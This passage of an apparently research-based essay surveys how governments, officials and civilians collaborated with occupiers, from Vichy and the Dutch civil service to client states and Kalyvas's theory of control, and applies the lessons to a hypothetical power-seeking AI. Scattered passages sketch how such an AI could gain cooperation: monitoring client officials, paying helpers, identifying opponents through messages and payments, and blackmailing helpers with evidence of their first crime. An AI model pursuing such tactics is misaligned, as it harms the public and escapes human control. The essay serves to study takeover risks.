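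The French army rotated regiments through the Battle of Verdun so that the survivors could rest, and it treated ordinary infantry regiments as interchangeable. Pétain held direct command there only from late February until 1 May 1916. About 53% of the regiments served under him at Verdun, while the others arrived later or fought elsewhere. Because each regiment recruited from particular places, the timing of the rotation gave some towns a connection to Pétain more or less by chance, and the study relies on this. Cagé and colleagues found that these towns had voted much like the others in 1914 and lost a similar share of their people in the First World War.

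For each of nearly 35,000 municipalities, the economists calculated

log[(listed collaborators + 1) / (population in 1936 + 1)]

and related it to the share of the municipality's regiments that had served at Verdun under Pétain. They compared places within the same department, a French administrative district, and adjusted for whether a regiment had been at Verdun at all, for population and for votes in 1914. Towns whose regiments served under Pétain had about 7% more collaborators per person. Regiments that fought at Verdun after he left made no such difference to their home towns, nor did regiments that served under him at other points in his career.

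The online appendix to *Heroes and Villains* repeats the analysis with names from other sources, an American intelligence list and records of French volunteers who fought against the Soviet Union, and still finds an effect of 6 or 7%. The result is therefore unlikely to come from some oddity in how Paillole gathered his names. Comparing only towns near the borders between recruiting areas gives an effect of about 10%, though with much more uncertainty.

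The effect is small in absolute terms. French municipalities averaged about two and a half listed collaborators each, so a 7% increase would add roughly one name for every five or six municipalities. This estimate is approximate because more than half of the municipalities had nobody on the list, and the formula adds one to every count, which affects the size of the percentage.

Cagé and colleagues think that veterans of Verdun made Pétain's politics respectable in their home towns. People trusted these men because they had risked their lives for France, and the men had a reason to keep defending Pétain, since his disgrace would diminish the honour they shared with him. The voting records fit this explanation. Between the wars, these towns began to vote differently from others, first less for the communists and then more for the right, especially in 1936, after Pétain had begun to take political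 positions in public.

The head of the Milice, Joseph Darnand, is their most striking example. He served under Pétain at Verdun, received a medal from him in 1918 and won more decorations fighting the Germans in 1940. He escaped from a prisoner-of-war camp and swore revenge on the Nazis. He was still approaching the Resistance in 1943, but he finished the war in a Waffen-SS uniform. A census of collaborators and resisters might have counted him as either, depending on the year.

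The study compares towns, so it can't show whether the veterans themselves collaborated more or persuaded their neighbours to. It also can't measure Pétain's influence on France as a whole, because people in every town heard him on the radio. If his endorsement persuaded everyone to some extent, the 7% is only the additional effect of having local men who had served with him, and his total effect could have been much larger.

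The study also found a difference of similar size that had nothing to do with Verdun. The part of France that Vichy governed had 6 or 7% fewer listed collaborators per person than the part the Germans occupied from the start. The economists suggest that people in the occupied zone had more opportunities to work with the Germans. The line between the zones wasn't drawn at random, so this comparison is weaker than the one about Pétain. But if they are right, some people in the south who aren't on the list would have been on it if the Germans had arrived sooner.

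## Why governments and officials worked for foreign powers

About 1,500 Germans could administer France because the French government ordered its own staff to cooperate, so the Germans didn't have to recruit officials one by one. A hostile power that wins over a country's leaders also gets its police, tax offices, railways and files, and most of the staff never separately decide to help it.

### How France came to collaborate

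The French government still had a choice after its defeat in June 1940. Prime Minister Paul Reynaud wanted to leave the country and keep fighting from overseas, where France had colonies and a large navy. According to *Initial Choices and Conditions*, a comparative history of how governments responded to invasion, he cited the example of the Dutch queen and cabinet, who had just moved to London.

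Reynaud was defeated by two men he had appointed in May. He had made Pétain his deputy, to win support on the right, and General Maxime Weygand commander of the army. Weygand put his forces into a last line north of Paris and refused to hold any back for a withdrawal to North Africa. When the line failed, Reynaud proposed that the army surrender while the government left the country, and Weygand took this as an attack on the army's honour. Pétain told the cabinet on 16 June that leaders who went abroad would be deserting their people, and that their duty was to stay and get terms that would relieve the suffering. With millions of refugees on the roads, many people found this convincing. Reynaud resigned that day, and Pétain replaced him and asked for an armistice.

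Germany had a reason to offer bearable terms, because the French fleet and colonies might otherwise have fought on beside Britain. It left two-fifths of the country unoccupied and seized neither the fleet nor the empire. But the armistice (WW2DB, *Franco-German Armistice*, 1940) obliged the French government to support German regulations in the occupied zone "with every means" and to carry them out through its own administration. France had to pay for the occupation and could keep only the troops it needed for domestic order, in numbers that Germany and Italy would set. French prisoners of war would stay in German camps until a peace treaty, and Germany could cancel the agreement if France didn't comply. The peace treaty never came, but these terms may have looked temporary to somebody who expected Germany to win soon.

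On 10 July the French parliament voted 569 to 80 to let Pétain draft a new constitution. He sent the members home and took most powers himself.

His government then began to act against its old political opponents. In *Confronting the Histories of Vichy and European Fascism*, Robert Paxton, whose 1972 book helped discredit the story of a united French resistance, told Dawsey that the Germans wanted military security and booty in 1940 and at first showed little interest in how Vichy ran France internally. Vichy's programme came mostly from the French quarrels of the 1930s, especially the conservative reaction to the Popular Front, the left-wing alliance that had won the 1936 election. Its first anti-Jewish laws were its own idea. Germany was then trying to expel German Jews into France, and it stopped when Vichy protested. Vichy could therefore sometimes get its way by objecting, which weakens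 the claim that it had no choice.

The Vichy government's defenders later said that Germany had made the first approaches. Atkin, in *Collaboration*, treats this as a myth that apologists constructed. Pétain didn't claim it at the time. The Ashburton Guardian (1940), a New Zealand newspaper, reported him as saying that he had met Hitler of his own free will and without pressure.

Admiral François Darlan, who became Pétain's deputy, went further in 1941. He believed that Germany would win, and he wanted lower occupation costs and the release of French prisoners, according to Defense Media Network's *The Failure of Collaboration*. Hitler offered to match any French concession with an equal one. France had no way to enforce this offer, and Germany still held a million and a half French prisoners. Darlan accepted. In *Vice Premier Darlan's Broadcast to the French People*, Darlan (1941) said that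 France was choosing her road freely, but also that the choice was between life and death. He spent much of the speech blaming the defeat on the governments of 1919 to 1939, which he accused of legalising "laziness and disorder".

Vichy's wish to keep its authority led it to collaborate further. *Vichy France and the Jews* explains that whenever the Germans intervened in the occupied zone, Vichy could either let them act and lose some control over its own territory, or do the work for them. It almost always chose to do the work. In October 1940, Germany ordered trustees to take over Jewish businesses. Vichy feared losing parts of the economy to the Germans, so it created an agency to ensure the trustees were French. The next month, a German official wrote that the French would now share the responsibility and that Germany would have the French administration at its disposal. By the summer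 of 1941, half of the Jews in Paris had no way to make a living. Vichy then extended the policy to the unoccupied zone, simply to keep its administration uniform.

In June 1942 Germany demanded the arrest of 40,000 Jews. Vichy first answered that the Germans should make the arrests in the occupied zone themselves, and that French police would hand over only foreign Jews from the south. René Bousquet, the chief of police, told German officials this, according to an account reproduced by PHDN, a French history website. The answer embarrassed the Germans, who badly wanted French police to make the arrests. Jackson notes that Bousquet had never objected to the deportations in principle and had found it "embarrassing" that his men should carry them out. But he was trying to recover control of policing in the occupied zone and didn't want German raids there, so he agreed that French police would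 arrest foreign Jews in both zones. On 16 and 17 July they arrested almost 13,000 people in Paris, nearly all of whom the Germans murdered.

### Nationalists on both sides

Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, use the case of France to argue that nationalism can lead people to accept foreign rule or collaborate with it as readily as to resist it. The common view among scholars is that it leads to resistance. Politicians connect national feeling to other goals, and those goals affect how people act on it. The French right expected Germany to win and saw collaboration as a way to suppress the French left. Most French elites supported collaboration, while the mass of citizens passively accepted it. Since collaborators and resisters were both nationalists, Kocher and colleagues conclude that nationalism can't explain why some people collaborated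 and others resisted. They attribute the difference to the international situation and to competition within French politics.

In 1940, both supporters and opponents of France's armistice with Germany said they were serving their country. General Charles de Gaulle, who had flown to London to continue the war, appealed over the radio to honour, good sense and the higher interest of the fatherland. Weygand later defended the armistice in the name of honour and the higher interest of the country. Vichy called de Gaulle a traitor, and Darlan called the politicians who had sailed for North Africa cowards who were abandoning the French people. Few in France had heard de Gaulle's early broadcasts, and fewer still agreed with him.

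Cagé and colleagues found that towns connected to Pétain at Verdun had more collaborators than other towns did. This also counts against the simple view, since the towns with the Verdun connection had reason to be proud of a victory over Germany.

Although the Vichy government collaborated with Germany, its secret service arrested about 2,000 people for spying for Germany between 1940 and 1942, according to Bowles (2005), a review of a book by the historian Simon Kitson. The officers who ran the operation were nationalists and strongly anti-German. In March 1942 they listed enemy weapons that France should prepare to face, of which ten were German, one was British and one was American. Vichy executed between about twenty and forty of the spies. At least 80% of those arrested were French citizens, and some were nationalists from Brittany, Alsace-Lorraine or North Africa who hoped that Germany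 would help them win independence.

Colonel Paillole, whose service later compiled the list of French collaborators, always maintained that the arrests had complemented the Resistance. Kitson thinks they did more for Vichy, because they protected the government's independence, and Vichy needed some independence to have anything to bargain with.

The French case shows that nationalism alone isn't enough to produce resistance. It can't show that nationalism made no difference, because nearly everybody involved was a nationalist, leaving no indifferent group for comparison. National feeling might still have made resisters more determined once they had another reason to resist. Circumstances better explain when people resisted or collaborated. French Communists were cautious in 1940, while the Soviet Union had a pact with Germany, and support for the collaborationist movements fell when Germany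 began to lose.

People could interpret loyalty to humanity as flexibly as French collaborators interpreted loyalty to France. A government that made a deal with a power-seeking AI would probably say it was protecting its citizens, and might believe it. It might also value the AI's help against the opposition or a rival country.

### Officials who stayed at their posts

The Netherlands had planned for an occupation. In 1937 its cabinet adopted guidelines, known as the *Aanwijzingen*, under which the monarch and ministers would go abroad and the civil service would stay. The secretaries-general, the top officials in each ministry, were to keep the administration running "in the interests of the population". This phrase also meant that they should stop if staying did the population more harm than good, but the guidelines left officials to judge when that point had come.

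The plan followed the Hague Convention of 1907, under which an occupying army takes charge of public order but respects the country's laws as far as it can. *Initial Choices and Conditions* points out that this assumes the army's interests are clearly separate from civilians' daily life. By 1940 an occupier could make as much use of a country's factories, railways and population registers as of its barracks.

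Under this arrangement, the Dutch avoided the kind of dispute the French had over who was the traitor. Officials in The Hague could work with the Germans without rejecting the queen, who could keep fighting from London without condemning the officials. But administrators would have to decide when to stop cooperating, and their political leaders were abroad.

Van Setten, quoted in NL Times (2023), describes close and rather friendly relations between Dutch civil servants and their German supervisors in these years. Each ministry had several dozen of these supervisors, and nothing could happen without their initials. Most were able professionals who liked living in the Netherlands and wanted to stay there, particularly as the bombing of Germany grew worse. Together with their Dutch colleagues, they kept out pushy and incompetent members of the Dutch Nazi party. This was a real benefit of Dutch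 officials staying in their posts, but it also gave them a common interest with the people they were supposed to be restraining.

On 28 August 1940 the Germans told the Dutch interior ministry to stop appointing and promoting Jews. The secretaries-general discussed the order several times, protested and then carried it out, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*. Later, when the Germans began moving Jews from other towns to Amsterdam, the senior official at the ministry asked what they intended to do with them. He described the reply in a draft letter, now in the collection of EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research. A German police leader had told him, very politely, that there would be no more discussion of the matter and that he should not interfere, because the occupiers didn't consider Jews to be Dutch. On that view,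 the instruction to serve the population no longer covered Jews.

The Dutch writer Rob Bakker has studied the officials who kept the records used in the persecution of the Jews. In *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering*, his article on the post-war purge of officials, he concludes that the anti-Jewish measures broke the 1937 guidelines, the constitution and the Hague rules, and that no official ever had to answer for them.

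When Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, the Danish army fought for a few hours. The cabinet then negotiated terms that kept the king, ministers and civil service in place. Danish politicians preferred to call this policy "negotiation". Germany wanted Denmark mainly as a route to Norway, regarded Danes as racial equals and was glad to use fewer troops. Denmark was fairly prosperous for the first two years of the occupation.

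*Danish Reactions to German Occupation* (Holbraad, 2017) traces Denmark's policy of cooperating with the German occupiers to two centuries of mostly staying out of great-power conflicts. An eighteenth-century head of government described the approach as "to plead our case and steal our way through as best we can". Danish historians still disagree about the policy. The first to write about the occupation sided with the resistance, while later ones have been more willing to defend limited cooperation.

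In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded that the Danish government introduce the death penalty for saboteurs. The cabinet refused and stopped governing, but the permanent officials kept running their ministries.

### What the lesser evil protected

Officials who stayed usually explained their decision by saying that somebody worse would take the job if they resigned, and that by staying they could delay orders, soften them or warn people.

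The argument deserves most sympathy when the people making it were themselves in danger. The Germans set up the Jewish Council of Amsterdam in 1941, and many of its members at first tried to act in the interests of Dutch Jews. The council also passed on anti-Jewish measures and eventually assisted in the deportations. Bart van der Boom, whose book on the council is called *The Politics of the Lesser Evil*, argues that the Dutch have since judged it too harshly (Leiden University, 2022).

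In France, the government version of this argument became known as the "shield". Vichy's defenders said that Pétain had shielded the French from something worse, while de Gaulle had been the sword. Deportation figures seem at first to support them. The table combines Jackson's percentages with Søbye's count for Norway, from *Jewish persecution during World War II*.

| Country | National leadership | Share of Jews deported |
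|---|---|---|
| Denmark | King and cabinet stayed, and the cabinet stopped governing in 1943 | about 7% |
| France | Government stayed and made an armistice | about 24% |
| Belgium | Cabinet left, senior officials stayed | about 45% |
| Norway | King and cabinet left, Norwegian Nazis became ministers | about 55% |
| Netherlands | Queen and cabinet left, senior officials stayed | about 78% |

Jackson writes that 7% of Danish Jews perished, but this is probably the share deported, since Søbye counts 77 deaths among 5,600 people. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* reports that around 40% of Belgian Jews did not survive. Neither correction changes the order of the countries by death rate.

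The two countries that kept a government lost the smallest shares of their Jewish populations. The historian Annie Kriegel, who survived the persecution in France, argued that more Jews would have died there if the Vichy state had not existed. It stood partly between the Germans and the population, while in some other countries the Germans could give orders directly to the local police. Vichy sometimes refused German demands. It never imposed the yellow star in the south, and in August 1943 it refused to strip more Jews of their citizenship.

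Five countries are too few to settle this, and they differed in many other ways. Germany didn't try to deport Danish Jews until 1943, and they escaped by boat to neutral Sweden. Dutch Jews lived in a small, urbanised country with weaker rescue networks than Belgium's. Slovakia had its own government but still handed over its Jews. Holbraad doubts that comparing Denmark with other occupied countries is useful at all.

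Changes within France over time are better evidence, and they count against the shield argument. French police made about three-quarters of the arrests. Germany had only 2,500 to 3,000 police in France in mid-1942, about half of Judt's figure, and when one of their chiefs asked for 250 more men the next year, Berlin refused. From July to September 1942, with full French help, the Germans deported about 3,000 people a week. After Vichy became slightly less cooperative that September, they never reached that rate again. In Nice in the autumn of 1943, they hoped to catch 25,000 Jews but, without French police or records, found 1,800. Some of this difference must be because the victims knew the danger by then and had gone into hiding. Still, the Germans plainly couldn't have done by themselves what French officials did for them in 1942.

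Laval's defenders said he had sacrificed foreign Jews to save French ones. About 12% of French Jews died, compared with 41% of foreign Jews. But if the Germans lacked the men and information to arrest large numbers of either group, France could have protected French Jews without giving up foreign ones, by refusing to help with the arrests. Once the Germans were making the arrests themselves, they made no distinction between French and foreign Jews.

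In occupied Norway, ordinary administrative work helped the Germans persecute Jews. In May 1940 the Germans ordered the Oslo police to confiscate radios belonging to Jews. The German lists were incomplete, so the police used the telegraph service's register of radio licences to improve them. In December 1941 the police ministry ordered 700 rubber stamps with a two-centimetre letter J, at 0.67 kroner each, to mark Jewish passports. The people who made, paid for and posted the stamps were doing routine office work. German commissioners supervised the Norwegian ministries but left the administration to them, so many measures looked like Norwegian decisions.

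Leif Konstad, who ran Norway's passport office and was notorious for turning refugees away, refused to give the Germans the register of refugees. On the day of the invasion, a Labour Party official asked him to get rid of it. Konstad gave it to him at once, and he buried it. The Gestapo, the German secret police, interrogated Konstad many times that April but never learned where it was. According to Søbye, this saved many lives.

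The lesser-evil argument is therefore weakest when the hostile power is short of people or information, because it then needs the official who is thinking of staying. The argument grows stronger as replacements become easier to find. A walkout by ministry staff would greatly hinder an AI that still needed their passwords and local knowledge, even if it had assured each of them that somebody else would do the job. The same walkout would have little effect on an AI that could run the ministry's systems by itself.

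### Ruling through a client

A client government is a local government that depends on a foreign power, its patron, and largely serves that power's interests. Ruling through a client is cheap, but the client has its own aims and the patron can't see everything it does. Economists recognize the same problem between employers and employees.

Eli Berman and David Lake apply this idea to nine cases in *Proxy Wars* (2019), a book about how powerful states get local allies to suppress threats for them. In its simplest form, a client will do a task if

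b + q(r + p) > c

Here b is what the client gains from the task itself, and c is what it loses by doing it. The patron offers a reward r for doing the task and a punishment p for neglecting it, and q is the chance that the patron can tell whether the client did it. If the two sides want the same thing, b is large and the patron can simply help. If they don't, whether the client complies depends on the rewards, the punishments and the patron's ability to check. Berman and Lake find that clients usually comply when patrons use incentives suited to the client's domestic politics. If interests diverge too far, the patron must do the job itself or give up on indirect control.

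*How Readily Would People Collaborate with a Power-Seeking AI? Evidence from Historical Collaboration* includes occupied Denmark among its cases. For three years the Danish government kept order with little effort from Germany. Then the task became executing Danes, and Germany could offer nothing that would make this worthwhile for the Danish government.

Bowles describes a further difficulty for Germany, which needed Vichy to be too weak to affect the war yet strong enough to suppress dissent and protect Germany's plunder of the economy. To monitor Vichy, Germany more than doubled its intelligence staff in southern France in the year after the armistice. Its agents found hidden weapons and soldiers training in guerrilla warfare, and concluded that Pétain might be preparing to change sides. He had no such plan, and Germany misjudged him even though it had spies among his own guards.

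Weakness can also give a client power over its patron. The Soviet Union created East Germany, and Soviet tanks rescued its government from an uprising in 1953. More than two and a half million people left the country between 1949 and 1961, many through the open border in Berlin. East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, wanted to close the border, but Soviet leaders refused for years because closing it would make communism look bad everywhere. In *Driving the Soviets up the Wall* (2003), the historian Hope Harrison argues that Ulbricht kept pressing, sometimes acting without permission, until the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to the Berlin Wall. Khrushchev couldn't punish him much because the Soviet Union would lose more than Ulbricht would if East Germany collapsed.

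The Afghan government was a client of the United States for nearly twenty years. The Taliban took their first provincial capital of the final offensive on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August. SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the biggest single cause of the army's failure. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on Afghan forces but had built them to fight with American air support, and the Afghan air force couldn't maintain its aircraft without foreign contractors. In 2020 the United States negotiated its withdrawal with the Taliban and left the Afghan government out of the talks, which damaged morale and made the government look irrelevant.

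SIGAR also found that Afghan leaders didn't believe the Americans would leave, so p in the formula was close to zero. The US government had complained about corruption for years but kept paying, so President Ashraf Ghani had little reason to take its warnings seriously, and he went on replacing commanders with loyalists. Once it was clear that the Americans were leaving, many soldiers saw no point in dying for a government that seemed about to collapse, and whole units surrendered by agreement.

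The United States was an ally of that government, so the comparison with a hostile AI is about dependence. An AI patron might have a much larger q than any foreign power. If it ran a client government's computers, it could read every order and notice every delay, and officials would have far less room for the quiet obstruction that the lesser-evil argument depends on. But an AI that was still hiding couldn't threaten anyone openly, so it would have to rely on what its clients already wanted. A government that depended on the AI to function might also fall quickly if somebody cut the AI off.

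### From bargaining to service

The officials in these cases seldom recognised a moment when they stopped bargaining with the occupier and began working for it. However, the record shows some changes in their behaviour that a person inside an institution might notice at the time.

Officials who negotiate with a foreign power can move from arguing about whether something should happen to arguing about who should do it. By July 1942 René Bousquet, the head of the Vichy police, was negotiating with the Germans over which police force would arrest Jews, and Vichy counted it as a success that French police would do it. A ministry dealing with an AI might similarly begin by asking whether the AI should control the power grid, and end up insisting only that a minister sign its orders.

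Officials also start to offer help without being asked. According to Jackson, Bousquet suggested that the Germans also take the foreign Jews interned in the south, where Germany had no jurisdiction. He then told local officials to "break all resistance" and asked for the names of any whose zeal was in doubt. When an institution checks its own staff for reluctance in this way, the foreign power has less need to monitor them itself.

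Governments and officials may also narrow the group whose interests they consider. Vichy first bargained on behalf of France, then only on behalf of French citizens, and came to use foreign Jews as bargaining chips. Dutch officials were serving the population, but a German policeman told them who belonged to it.

Protest is harder to interpret, because officials who protest and then comply, as the Dutch secretaries-general did in August 1940, can feel that they have resisted. A better test is whether the other side has recently dropped a demand. Germany stopped sending its Jews into France when Vichy objected, and after French churches protested in 1942, Laval asked the Germans not to set him any new targets.

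Leaders may also stop wanting anyone to assess the results of collaboration. In May 1941, Petain told the French that it was no longer for public opinion to measure the risks, and that they should follow him "without mental reservation" (*Marshal Petain's Speech to the French People*, 1941).

Finally, an institution may keep collaborating because nobody has settled what would make it stop. The Danish cabinet did stop governing when it faced a demand it would not meet. Dutch officials had written instructions to leave if staying did more harm than good, but the instructions didn't list which acts would meet that condition, so an official who was unsure could keep putting off the decision.

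## Why ordinary people cooperated with occupiers

People who hold no office can still feed an occupier's soldiers, join its militia or tell it where its enemies are hiding. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, argues that whether they do depends mainly on who controls the place where they live, much less on which side they prefer. He is writing about irregular wars, in which at least one side hides among civilians instead of holding a front line. Many occupations that met armed resistance were irregular wars.

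### What people do and what they want

"Popular support" can mean what people want or what they do, and the two often differ in wartime. Kalyvas gives the example of Hiep Hoa, a South Vietnamese village where the government and the communist Vietcong both demanded loyalty. A rice farmer there might attend a Vietcong rally at midnight, acting the part of an exploited peasant while an organiser watched. In the morning he might send his children to the government's new school and vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong would then report that 90% of the villagers actively supported the revolution, while the village chief would report that more than 95% had voted, almost all for anti-communists.

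Both reports could be accurate about what the villagers had done, but neither would show which side they hoped would win. Usage figures for an AI system that employers require have the same weakness.

People who live under an occupier do not necessarily support those who fight it. The Vichy authorities, who opened and read private mail, found 4,352 letters from December 1943 that mentioned acts they classed as terrorism in the Montpellier region. Of these, 3,976 (91%) were hostile to the resistance and only 142 were sympathetic. The true share of sympathisers was probably higher, because anyone who suspected that the authorities were reading the post had good reason not to praise the resistance. But the people who condemned it did not have to raise the subject at all. Their hostility does not mean they wanted Germany to win, as they may have feared reprisals.

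Kalyvas assumes little about people's wishes because they are hard to observe. In his account, a small minority is strongly committed to one side, while most people have weaker preferences and want to survive. A common rule of thumb puts active supporters at about 5% of the population. A study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 found an average of 7% for both sides combined. In Lebanon, about 3% of the population belonged to a militia at some point during fifteen years of war, and fewer than 20% actively supported any faction. But in the parts of El Salvador that one researcher studied, about a third of the peasants who hadn't fled supported the rebels.

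### How control produces cooperation

The theory divides places into five kinds by how much control each side has. The middle column of the table lists the signs Kalyvas used to classify villages in Greece.

| Who controls the place | Signs of control | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The occupier, fully | Its troops are in or near the village and move freely day and night | People cooperate with the occupier, which has few enemies left there to kill |
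| Mostly the occupier | Its troops move freely, but a secret rebel group meets in the village | Some people inform on the rebels, and the occupier kills those they name |
| Neither side | Troops are in the village but don't move freely at night, when rebels visit regularly | People are afraid to inform, so neither side kills many chosen individuals |
| Mostly the rebels | Rebels move freely, but the occupier has a secret group in the village | Some people inform on the occupier's helpers, and the rebels kill them |
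| The rebels, fully | Rebels move freely and the occupier has no secret group | People cooperate with the rebels, and the occupier attacks the village as a whole |

Fear is the most obvious reason to cooperate with whoever controls a village, but Kalyvas identifies six others. An army that stays can protect its helpers from the other side. It can register the inhabitants and watch newcomers. It can also keep its promises. The Vietcong could lower peasants' rents only where they were strong, and peasants near main roads and military posts paid far higher rents. Control also makes an army look likely to win. A young man who grows up where only one side recruits may join it without thinking of this as a choice. Finally, outsiders may treat everyone in a place as an enemy. On the Philippine island of Leyte, guerrillas assumed that the people of Tacloban were pro-Japanese because they lived in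 a garrison town, which gave the townspeople reason to fear the guerrillas.

Kalyvas accepts that an army sometimes controls a village because the villagers already liked it, especially early in a war, but this doesn't easily explain some of his cases. In Nicaragua, many mountain areas supported the Sandinista rebels in the 1970s, while the government held the towns. After the Sandinistas came to power, they held the towns, and many of the same mountain areas supported the contras who were rebelling against them. In South Vietnam, the authorities forced peasants into refugee camps. Many peasants resented this so much that they began to sympathise with the Vietcong, but the camps never became a security problem, and most refugees cooperated with the government.

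People's preferences may later change to match their behaviour. One town in northern Spain was deeply divided when Nationalist forces took it at the start of the civil war in 1936. The local Republican leaders soon lost their lives, and the Nationalists drafted young men from families on both sides. The number of people who neglected their Easter duties, a rough measure of opposition to the Nationalists, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. At first people conformed mostly out of fear, but the next generation was united in support of the Nationalists.

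If people responded to an AI in a similar way, opinion polls taken before a takeover would poorly predict how many would cooperate afterwards.

### Informers and reprisals

An army fighting a hidden enemy badly needs information. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. A villager who knew where the insurgents were could therefore save the army more than a hundred operations.

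But informing can be disastrous if the army then leaves. In 1971, a pro-Pakistan volunteer in Bangladesh guided soldiers to a rebel hideout. He came home to find his three sons dead and a daughter kidnapped. Robert Thompson, a British counterinsurgency expert, warned that asking people to take the government's side in an area it couldn't hold was asking them to commit suicide.

The least obvious prediction in the table is that killings of chosen individuals should be most common where one side is strong enough to protect informers but its enemy still has helpers. The need for protection explains this. In an evenly contested village, both sides want information, but anyone who gives it to one side can expect retaliation from the other. Where one side has full control, informing is safe, but there is hardly anybody left to inform on.

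An army without informers often punishes people at random or a whole village for what a few people did. Kalyvas argues that this indiscriminate violence backfires in civil wars because obedience no longer keeps anyone safe. A German report from the occupied Soviet Union described how an average citizen might reason. If he stayed with the Germans, the Bolsheviks would shoot him when they returned, and if they didn't return, the Germans would shoot him sooner or later, so he would probably be safer with the partisans.

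In occupied Poland, belonging to the resistance could be safer than staying out of it. Members often had better identity papers and had prepared answers to the usual police questions, and their organisation could hide them or pay bribes. People who relied on their innocence took fewer precautions. Near Parma in 1944, an Italian Fascist went to his front door to welcome German soldiers. They asked for his documents, and when he came back with his identity card they shot him in front of his children.

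Indiscriminate violence also makes people angry. Immediately after the Guatemalan army killed about fifty people in the village of La Estancia, forty young men and women left to join the guerrillas. But angry people need an organisation to join. Argentina's armed left hoped that army repression would set off a revolution. Instead, the army destroyed the armed groups, and the population had no alternative but to obey.

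Kalyvas presents his claim that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive as a conjecture. Nobody knows how many people would have joined the rebels without such violence, and a few detailed studies found that it sometimes worked better than most writers think. An AI that harmed people indiscriminately might drive some into resistance, but probably only while some organisation could still protect them.

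### The Greek villages and later tests

Kalyvas tested his predictions in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where a communist-led resistance fought the Germans and their Greek militias. The conflict had become partly a civil war. Close writes in *Schism in Greek society under Axis occupation* that the resistance's leaders admitted they hated the collaborationist troops even more than the Germans who backed them.

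He compared the level of control in each village with the killings there. Targeted killings clustered in villages where one side was dominant but not in complete control, and were rare in evenly contested ones. The rebels' level of control was a better predictor of where they killed people than local politics was. Control depended largely on geography, which helps the argument because geography doesn't depend on people's political opinions.

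Killings are only indirect evidence of whether people cooperated. A study of northern Greece that Kalyvas cites used a more direct measure, the number of men who joined the communist-led resistance between 1942 and 1944. A village's distance from the main base of the army fighting the resistance predicted this number almost perfectly, while its Communist vote in 1936 predicted it poorly. Earlier political loyalties seemed to matter only among villages at the same distance.

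*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reviews later tests of the theory. One used the American military's data on hamlets in Vietnam. The Vietcong killed selected people most often in hamlets that they mostly but not fully controlled. The other side bombed and shelled hamlets most heavily where the Vietcong had full control. Both results fit the theory.

Other researchers found that strong armed groups could identify opponents in places they didn't control. Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja could pick out individuals in neighbourhoods that the rebels nearly controlled, getting most of their information from guerrillas who had changed sides rather than from residents. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found that Israel used selective violence in areas of the West Bank and Gaza that Palestinian factions largely controlled,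 which they attribute to the quality of Israel's information and its far greater power. An AI with access to people's messages and payments might likewise identify its opponents without local informers, so neighbours' reluctance to inform would protect those opponents less.

Prewar politics can also matter more than the original theory suggests. Laia Balcells studied the Spanish Civil War, which had clear front lines and little contested territory behind them. She found that the first killings of civilians were worst where rival political camps had been almost equally strong in elections. Later killings depended more on the war itself and were worst where the first round had been bad. Control therefore seems to be a better guide to behaviour in a long struggle than at the start of one.

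### Personal reasons

Control explains why cooperation was common in one village and rare in the next, but people also had their own reasons to cooperate. Some of the best evidence comes from the historian Paul Jankowski's study of Marseille court records, which Kalyvas cites. About 5% of the men who joined the collaborationist Milice did so out of conviction. Another 5% gave in to pressure from family or friends, and 10% wanted the jobs and privileges. The rest had several reasons, most commonly to avoid compulsory labour in Germany, which explained between a quarter and a third of all recruits. Some joined on the day their summons arrived.

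One recruit said that the Milice let him stay near his family and work, whereas joining the Resistance might have brought reprisals on his family. Young Frenchmen joined both sides to escape the labour draft. They were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city, and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside.

Pay could be enough for people with few alternatives. Two men who had joined the South Lebanese Army, a militia allied with Israel, said they were poor and that the militia offered the only work. Turkey paid its militia in Kurdish areas about $115 a month, and officials worried that some members would take their weapons to the hills if the money stopped. Material comfort could also help the resistance recruit. In occupied Greece, resistance fighters lived better than ordinary peasants and did less hard work.

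People who help for money may be less dependable. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, whose work Kalyvas reviews, argues that rich armed groups attract opportunists, while poor ones have to rely on shared beliefs or identity and so attract more committed people. An AI with plenty of money might quickly recruit many helpers, but it could lose them as fast if somebody froze its accounts.

Fear and private quarrels can matter more than the aims of either side. A member of the Turkish militia said he had no choice, because men in his village who refused to join had their homes burned down. When the French raised a militia in Calabria in 1806, many volunteers saw a chance to settle old vendettas, some with relatives.

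Others never made a clear decision. A Nicaraguan peasant who wanted nothing to do with the war happened to meet some contras in a forest and gave them food. He gradually became their courier. Two years later, under pressure from both the contras and the state security service, he became a full-time fighter. Giving them food had seemed harmless, but it made it hard for him to return to being neutral.

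People's reasons for staying may also differ from their reasons for joining. In Guatemala, many members of the army's village patrols had survived massacres by the same army, and joining was a way to protect their families. When one patrol was reluctant to kill, an officer made the men draw lots for executioners. Later, everyone in the patrol had to stab the victim, and before long some were volunteering. People who have taken part in such killings have more to fear if the other side wins. An AI could gain a similar hold over a helper by keeping evidence of the first crime he committed for it.

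### Occupied Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought many elected local leaders under occupation. *Become mayor or we will break your legs* (Petruniok, 2025), written for the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, analyses 133 cases of Russian persecution of local officials. In the first weeks, Russian forces did not systematically try to remove local leaders. In mid- to late March 2022, they began pressing local leaders to cooperate and detained many who refused. In more than 35% of the cases, they tried to win the official over in detention. Witnesses or other sources reported violence in 47 cases.

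One man from the Kherson region said that his captors beat him and then asked him to head the occupation administration. They showed him a sledgehammer and threatened to break his shoulders one at a time. He told them that he had taken an oath, that the people had elected him and that Ukraine punished collaboration. They replied that Ukraine no longer existed and that Russia would soon reach the Polish border. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, also often told officials that Russia was there "forever". If Kalyvas is right that people side with the expected winner, these claims added to the pressure to collaborate.

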